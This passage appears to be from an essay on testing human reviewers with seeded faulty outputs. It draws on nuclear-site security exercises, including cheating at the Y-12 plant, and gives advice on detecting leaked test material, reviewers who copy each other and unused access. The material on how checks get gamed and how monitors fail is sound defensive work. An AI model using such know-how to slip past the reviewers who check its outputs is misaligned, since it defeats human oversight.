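Nuclear sites have the most experience of testing a whole security force. In a mock attack, a team tries to break in while the guards defend the site. Both sides carry laser weapons, whereas in tests before the 11 September attacks, judges had to decide who had shouted "Bang!" first. According to Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Security*, American nuclear power plants faced a mock attack about every eight years before 11 September and about every three years afterwards.

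Bunn proposed using the test results to learn how the number of guards affects performance, and then correcting the computer models that help sites choose the size of their forces. He acknowledged that the tests are never fully realistic, because the guards know when one is happening. This makes shirking hard to measure, since guards who expect an attack that day are unlikely to relax and rely on their colleagues. The tests therefore probably make large forces look better than they are.

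Collecting enough results would also be expensive. At Y-12, the American nuclear weapons plant, a live test cost $50,000 to $85,000 in 2003. A hundred tests would have cost $5m to $8.5m. If the guards had won 80 of them, their true success rate could still have been anywhere from about 71% to 87%. The data would also need to show who took part. GAO found that the Department of Energy (DOE), which is responsible for the weapons plants, didn't require sites to track individual guards' participation.

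Guards may also do well only because the mock attackers use familiar methods. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) listed the attack scenarios used to test DOE's weapons sites as one of three key shortcomings and recommended a wider range. Seeded outputs need the same variety, including faults that the reviewers' training didn't cover.

Bunn advised that people independent of the guards should design the exercises, because he thought guard forces were unlikely to consider seriously that shirking might be undermining their own performance. A stronger reason is that some guards at Y-12 learned the details of a test before they took it.

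### Cheating at Y-12

On 26 June 2003, guards at Y-12 defended the site against four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two, but they won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two of the guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did. The inspectors judged the results tainted and unreliable.

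The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, and had replaced less prepared guards with better ones. Guards had allegedly covered the sensors that register a laser hit with tape, mud or Vaseline. The inspectors considered these accounts credible but found no documents to support or refute them. Two employees accused of involvement denied passing on secret details.

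Managers had also allegedly kept extra guards armed and ready, which could add six or seven people to the defence. An official of the guard company, Wackenhut, acknowledged that stand-by staff had taken part in past tests. This would have ruined the data Bunn wanted, because a researcher who recorded only the official number of guards would have underestimated how many it took to win.

Wackenhut helped plan the tests and took part in them, and DOE used an evaluation of the company's performance to set its fee. The company therefore knew about the tests in advance and had a financial interest in the results.

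Y-12 still had excellent ratings when three protesters broke in on 28 July 2012. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that these ratings relied on the contractors' self-assessments. Staff who tested security equipment had checked only that it was sending a signal, not that all its features worked. A feature that would probably have detected the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone was broken, and nobody knew for how long.

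DOE then ordered a full inspection, which included a written test of the guards' knowledge. The night before the test, an inspector found a copy in a patrol car. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), inspectors had sent the questions and answers to the site's main contractor to check for accuracy, partly because government officials at such sites often lacked the knowledge to check them. The contractor forwarded them to the guard company, whose officers passed them around as a training aid.

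The guard company's staff all denied intending to cheat. The inspector general had no direct evidence that they were lying but doubted them, partly because the document was clearly labelled as a test. Oak Ridge Today's *DOE inspector finds no evidence of cheating but questions testimony* (2012) reported that DOE had to postpone and rewrite the test, and that the company had since lost its contract to supply more than 500 guards.

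A review team could easily make the same mistake, because its most experienced reviewers are the obvious people to write or check the seeded outputs. Former reviewers or people from another team could write and check them instead. Nobody whose pay or reputation depends on the results, including supervisors, should know which outputs are seeded.

Changing the test without warning can also expose cheating. Lochbaum describes how Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors used to hold up cards with symbols along a plant's fence to check what the cameras could see. Security staff learned the symbols and passed them on to the people watching the screens. The inspectors then quietly switched to new cards, and someone reported seeing a symbol from the old set.

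Surprisingly good results are also worth checking. A reviewer who normally misses 20% of seeded outputs would catch 50 in a row by luck only about once in 70,000 tries. Such a streak could mean that the reviewer has improved or that the list of seeded outputs has leaked.

### Signs that the pool is too large

Unused accounts are the easiest sign to find. Someone who hasn't reviewed anything for three months is catching no errors but can still leak material. If the organisation wants that person as a backup, it can disable the account and restore it when needed.

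A second sign is that reviewers never disagree. Suppose two people judge the same 100 outputs, two of which are bad. If each independently misses 20% of bad outputs and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones, they should disagree on about ten. If they never disagree over several hundred outputs, one is probably copying the other's answer or approving without reading. The outputs may also be easy to judge, and a seeded test with harder ones would show which explanation is right.

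Finally, managers can ask what task each person's access is for and which errors it has helped catch. Under the principle of least privilege, they should remove access that nobody can justify. If they are unsure, they can remove it for a month and see whether anyone asks for it back or the results of the seeded-error tests get worse.
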